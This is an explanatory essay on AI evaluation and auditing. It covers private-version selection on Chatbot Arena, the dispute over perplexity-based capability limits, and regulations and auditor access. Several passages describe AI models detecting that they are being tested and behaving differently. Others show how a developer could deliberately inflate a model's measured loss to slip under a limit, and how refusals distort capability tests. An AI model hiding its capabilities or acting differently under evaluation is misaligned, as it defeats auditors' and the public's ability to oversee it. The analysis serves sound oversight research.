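| Whom to count | Which tasks and prompts to use | Easy or familiar prompts make the model look better |
| Which groups to compare | Which users and languages to cover | A test in English cannot reveal failures in Swahili |
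| What to pool | Whether to average over tasks | A good average can hide one dangerous skill |
| Which version of the tool to test | Which version and settings to test | The public may get a different model |
| Where to set the cut-off | How much capability counts as dangerous | A higher threshold makes the same model acceptable |
| Which result to report | Which runs to publish | The best of many runs is partly luck |

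### Where the comparison with hiring breaks down

The warehouse company could trim its applicant pool, but an expert with the records could restore the full pool. But neither mix of English and Swahili requests is the true one, so there is nothing to restore. The developer could copy the mix in its users' conversations, but only the developer has those records, and they are a poor basis for testing whether the model is dangerous. If one user in a million wants to build a weapon, a test that matches ordinary use would almost never include that person's questions.

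The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably conclude that it can't do the task, while one who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing it succeed. Better instructions, extra software tools or further training may raise the 5% itself, whereas more data in a hiring audit gives a more accurate estimate of a fixed rate. A tester who can't switch off the model's refusals may be measuring how often it refuses rather than what it can do, and a determined user might get around those refusals.

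A developer wants high scores when it tests a model for marketing and low scores when it tests the model for danger, and it can put more effort into the marketing tests. An auditor could require the developer to make at least as many attempts, and use tools at least as good, in the danger tests as in the marketing tests.

A model may also pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar style of question, and behave differently. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do something similar during emissions tests, but a model could learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. Even an honest developer could therefore publish misleading results. Secret questions prevent a developer from training on the answers, but a model may still behave differently if they look like test questions.

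### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, takes the choice of prompts away from developers. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise results. On the site's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

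1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52%.

Developers could still choose which of their models appeared in the ranking. A developer could see the scores of all its private versions and publish only the best one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled contests from the site in early 2025 to look for unreleased models under false names. They found 27 from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images.

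Many of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They also directly tested the effect of choosing the higher of two scores. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, so choosing the higher score could move Cohere past four models from other companies or laboratories. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

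LMArena, the site's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise, because their margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but a developer exploits this noise when it picks the higher score. Two identical models with margins that wide will typically score about 12 points apart.

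The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer can gain by testing many private versions. Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage, and at about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it, so the two figures imply very different spreads, with standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

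The operator's figure is plausible if the versions' scores differ only by luck. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would typically score about 14 points too high. But a developer's versions usually differ in more than luck. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair defense if the version that wins votes is also better for other purposes. If it has merely been tuned to please the site's visitors, its score is a weaker measure of its quality.

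Private testing also gives developers data for that kind of tuning. When the Cohere team ran three versions instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The operator replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment shows that a developer can train for this style of question, but not how many points this would add to its score on the leaderboard itself.

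Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it labels a privately tested model's score preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. It also publishes a list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

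New votes do much to correct for luck, because the developer did not use them to choose the model, but a developer that tested more versions still has an advantage. Arena's policy still lets developers test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw an unreleased model partway through testing. Singh and colleagues wanted every score published permanently and a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. The policy includes neither, so readers still can't tell how many versions a developer tried before the one it released.

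### A dispute over how to measure capability

Developers want their models to score well on leaderboards, but a limit on how capable models may become would give them a reason to make their models look less capable than they are. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed basing such limits on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers would compare their models by perplexity and agree not to pass certain levels until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

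Language models handle text in fragments called *tokens*. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. To measure how well it has learned, the developer gives it text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss figure for GPT-3.5 was about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. Its models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects the next important change in capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

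Perplexity has advantages for an auditor because nobody has to write exam questions or decide how many attempts to allow, and a developer can't easily dispute the arithmetic. But OpenAI measures it on its own unpublished code, and other developers would use their own. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's sample of unseen text is small, and that scores also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens.

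A model's loss per token depends partly on how it splits text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and its average loss is 0.90 per token. Another model splits it into 800 longer tokens. If both predict the whole passage equally well, the second model's loss per token is 0.90 × 1,000 ÷ 800 = 1.125. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but only if everyone used the same text.

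On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), calling loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports one objection, that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without making the model weaker.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign a probability of zero to something that does occur. A subtler version could be enough to avoid a limit. Suppose developers agree not to train a model with a loss below 0.76, and one of them has a model at 0.75. It trains the model to give a probability of one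 in a billion to a token that makes up a thousandth of the test text. Each occurrence of the token contributes −ln(10⁻⁹), or about 20.7, so the measured average loss rises by about 0.02, to 0.77. The developer could reverse the change after the test.

Kaplan's other main objection concerns *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Pretraining loss does not register it at all. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic calculates:

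| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 had the higher score. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier way to make models more capable.

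An estimate from outside both companies suggests that the limit would still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose files anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit might roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply exactly, since developers facing a limit would put more work into everything it didn't cover.

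Kaplan is right that loss is too narrow and too easy to manipulate to be the only limit, but his alternative also leaves important choices to the developer. He wants developers to track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He measured capability with Anthropic's version of a public index. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that this version relies mostly on Anthropic's internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. If Anthropic's private tests replaced OpenAI's private code, a different company would make the choice, but outsiders still couldn't check it.

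Pachocki had acknowledged several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the gains made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test text, and they support the limit as an imperfect start. They note that the proposal does not specify who would judge developers' compliance. Without a judge, a company that changed how it divides text into tokens would also decide whether the change was legitimate.

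### Pauses that developers chose themselves

Developers do sometimes hold back even when it puts them at a disadvantage. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. Two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". According to Faisal, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November, citing concerns about AI that improves itself.

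These pauses are some evidence that companies sometimes put safety ahead of competition. But the companies made both decisions themselves, and Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside body to verify what OpenAI does. An outsider can't count how often a stricter standard would also have required a pause. To know whether a pause made a model safer, an auditor would need results from the same tests before and after it.

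### Who chooses under current rules

Most laws that require AI audits let the company do much of the work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares seven laws and proposals from Europe and North America. Of these, only New York City's Local Law 144 and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers very large online platforms and search engines, always require an independent auditor. The Digital Services Act bars the same firm from auditing a platform for more than ten years in a row, while the limit in Gujarat was three years.

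| Rule | Who does the testing | What the company still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for hiring tools | The provider | The test data, within limits, and the metric |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice, for the most capable general models | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Most of the tests, and how much risk to accept |
| California's SB 53, for frontier models | The developer | The tests and the danger thresholds |
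| White House accord of 2026 | The company and an auditor it hires | The auditor and the internal standards |

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats hiring software as high-risk. The provider must check that the software meets the Act's requirements, but can do this without an outside body. Training and testing data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people the tool will assess. This rules out random numbers like those one New York auditor used, but the Act sets no minimum impact ratio, and "sufficiently" leaves about as much room for interpretation as the Uniform Guidelines do. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

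The Act's duties for general models began in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. The code covers some problems that hiring law never dealt with. Under the code, developers should try as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would, and guard against models that behave differently under testing. They should also use independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. But each developer defines the level of risk it will accept, much as if an employer could choose its own threshold for the four-fifths rule as long as it recorded the number first.

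California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they test models against those thresholds, and how they use outside evaluators. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers can't choose that number, but it may already be out of date. Faisal reports that Anthropic used fewer calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced. If Anthropic's count includes all the training that the law counts, those models would fall below the law's training threshold.

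Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have made a company's testing of hiring software for bias, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. They don't require an audit. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, required employers to assess their own high-risk tools every year, but legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

At the federal level, the main commitment on audits is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

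The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those the companies accepted in December. By December 31, 2026, each company must form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

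The order of the deadlines is a weakness. A company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to adopt the standards, so it may choose an auditor before either knows what the audit will measure. An auditor who helps write the standards could make them stricter, or could suggest ones the client is sure to meet. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

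*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a separate federal program that lets companies submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Developers don't choose the program's threshold, which is classified. They would find it hard to tune a model to a number they don't know, but the public can't judge whether that number is sensible.

### How much access auditors need

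An auditor who only reads a developer's report can't change any of the developer's choices. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least have *black-box access*, meaning they can put their own questions to a model without seeing how it works inside. In the Swahili example, an auditor could write 500 more requests in an afternoon. Black-box access also protects trade secrets and lets auditors use the same test on models built in different ways.

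They also propose treating an audit as a statistical test with a legal presumption. The choice of presumption can greatly change a model's chance of passing. Suppose a rule allows a model to give dangerous answers to at most 1% of a certain kind of request, and the model's true rate is 2%. If the law presumes that the model complies, the auditor has to prove otherwise. With 100 requests and a 5% limit on false alarms, the auditor needs at least four dangerous answers, and the model has an 86% chance of giving fewer. If the law instead presumes that the model fails, the developer needs about 299 requests without a single dangerous answer to show that the rate is below 1%. The same model has about a 0.2% chance of producing that result.

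The presumption also affects how large a test the developer wants. A developer that is presumed innocent benefits from a small test, just as an employer with 20 small warehouses benefits from keeping their figures separate. A developer that bears the burden of proof has a reason to pay for a large test. Putting the burden on the developer makes more sense for severe dangers, though requiring almost no failures could block models that are safer than those already in use.

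Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box access has limits. It can't reveal what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. The developer also controls the system behind the interface, and could give auditors a more cautious version than customers get. Cen and Alur treat the choice of metrics and standards as already settled, but the perplexity dispute suggests that developers have much of their discretion in that choice.

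Earlier in 2024, Casper and colleagues had asked for more in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, arguing that auditors should be able to inspect a model's internal workings, train it further, and see documents about how the developer built and tested it. Further training can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, and the documents could show which tests the developer ran but didn't publish.

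Proposals from late 2026 apply the same idea to limits on capability. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to catch developers that make a model's perplexity look worse than it is. The auditors would read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model to recover hidden abilities. Kaplan proposes placing outside evaluators inside companies, where they could check models that nobody else can use.

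| Arrangement | Choices it takes from the developer | Choices it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor reads the developer's report | None | All of them |
| Black-box access (Cen and Alur) | Prompts, languages and number of attempts | The version behind the interface, and which internal results to disclose |
| Access to the model's workings and documents (Casper and colleagues) | How hard to search for hidden abilities, and which past tests the auditor sees | Which models to hand over, and the danger threshold |
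| Training code, training data and shared test text (Larsen and colleagues) | The text used for perplexity, and hidden changes to the score | Abilities gained after pretraining, unless the rules cover them |
| Evaluators inside the company (Kaplan) | Which version to test, if they can see every model | Whom to admit, and what they may publish |

An auditor with deeper access depends less on the developer's choices but has to make more of its own. Two competent teams could train the same model in different ways and disagree about whether it can do something dangerous. If the developer chose the team, that choice could determine the audit's finding. Pymetrics' auditors had the source code and still missed the problem with real applicants, because they had agreed in advance on what to examine. An auditor with a model's complete files could also miss problems if its contract covered only one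 kind of risk.

Deep access is also hard to grant safely. A leaked copy of an advanced model could help criminals or a rival company, so a developer has a legitimate reason to give deep access to fewer people and to choose them carefully. Black-box access is easy enough to provide that several auditors can work independently, which makes it harder for a developer to benefit from choosing a lenient one.

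Kaplan's proposal would reach some models the other arrangements could miss. According to Faisal, the lowest point on Anthropic's published loss curve belongs to a system the company uses internally and has not released. Outsiders can't query a model like that, and a rule that applies only at release would not cover it. But evaluators who work inside a company depend on it for desks, computers and continued access. They would need at least the terms on payment and editing that Northeastern University negotiated with pymetrics.
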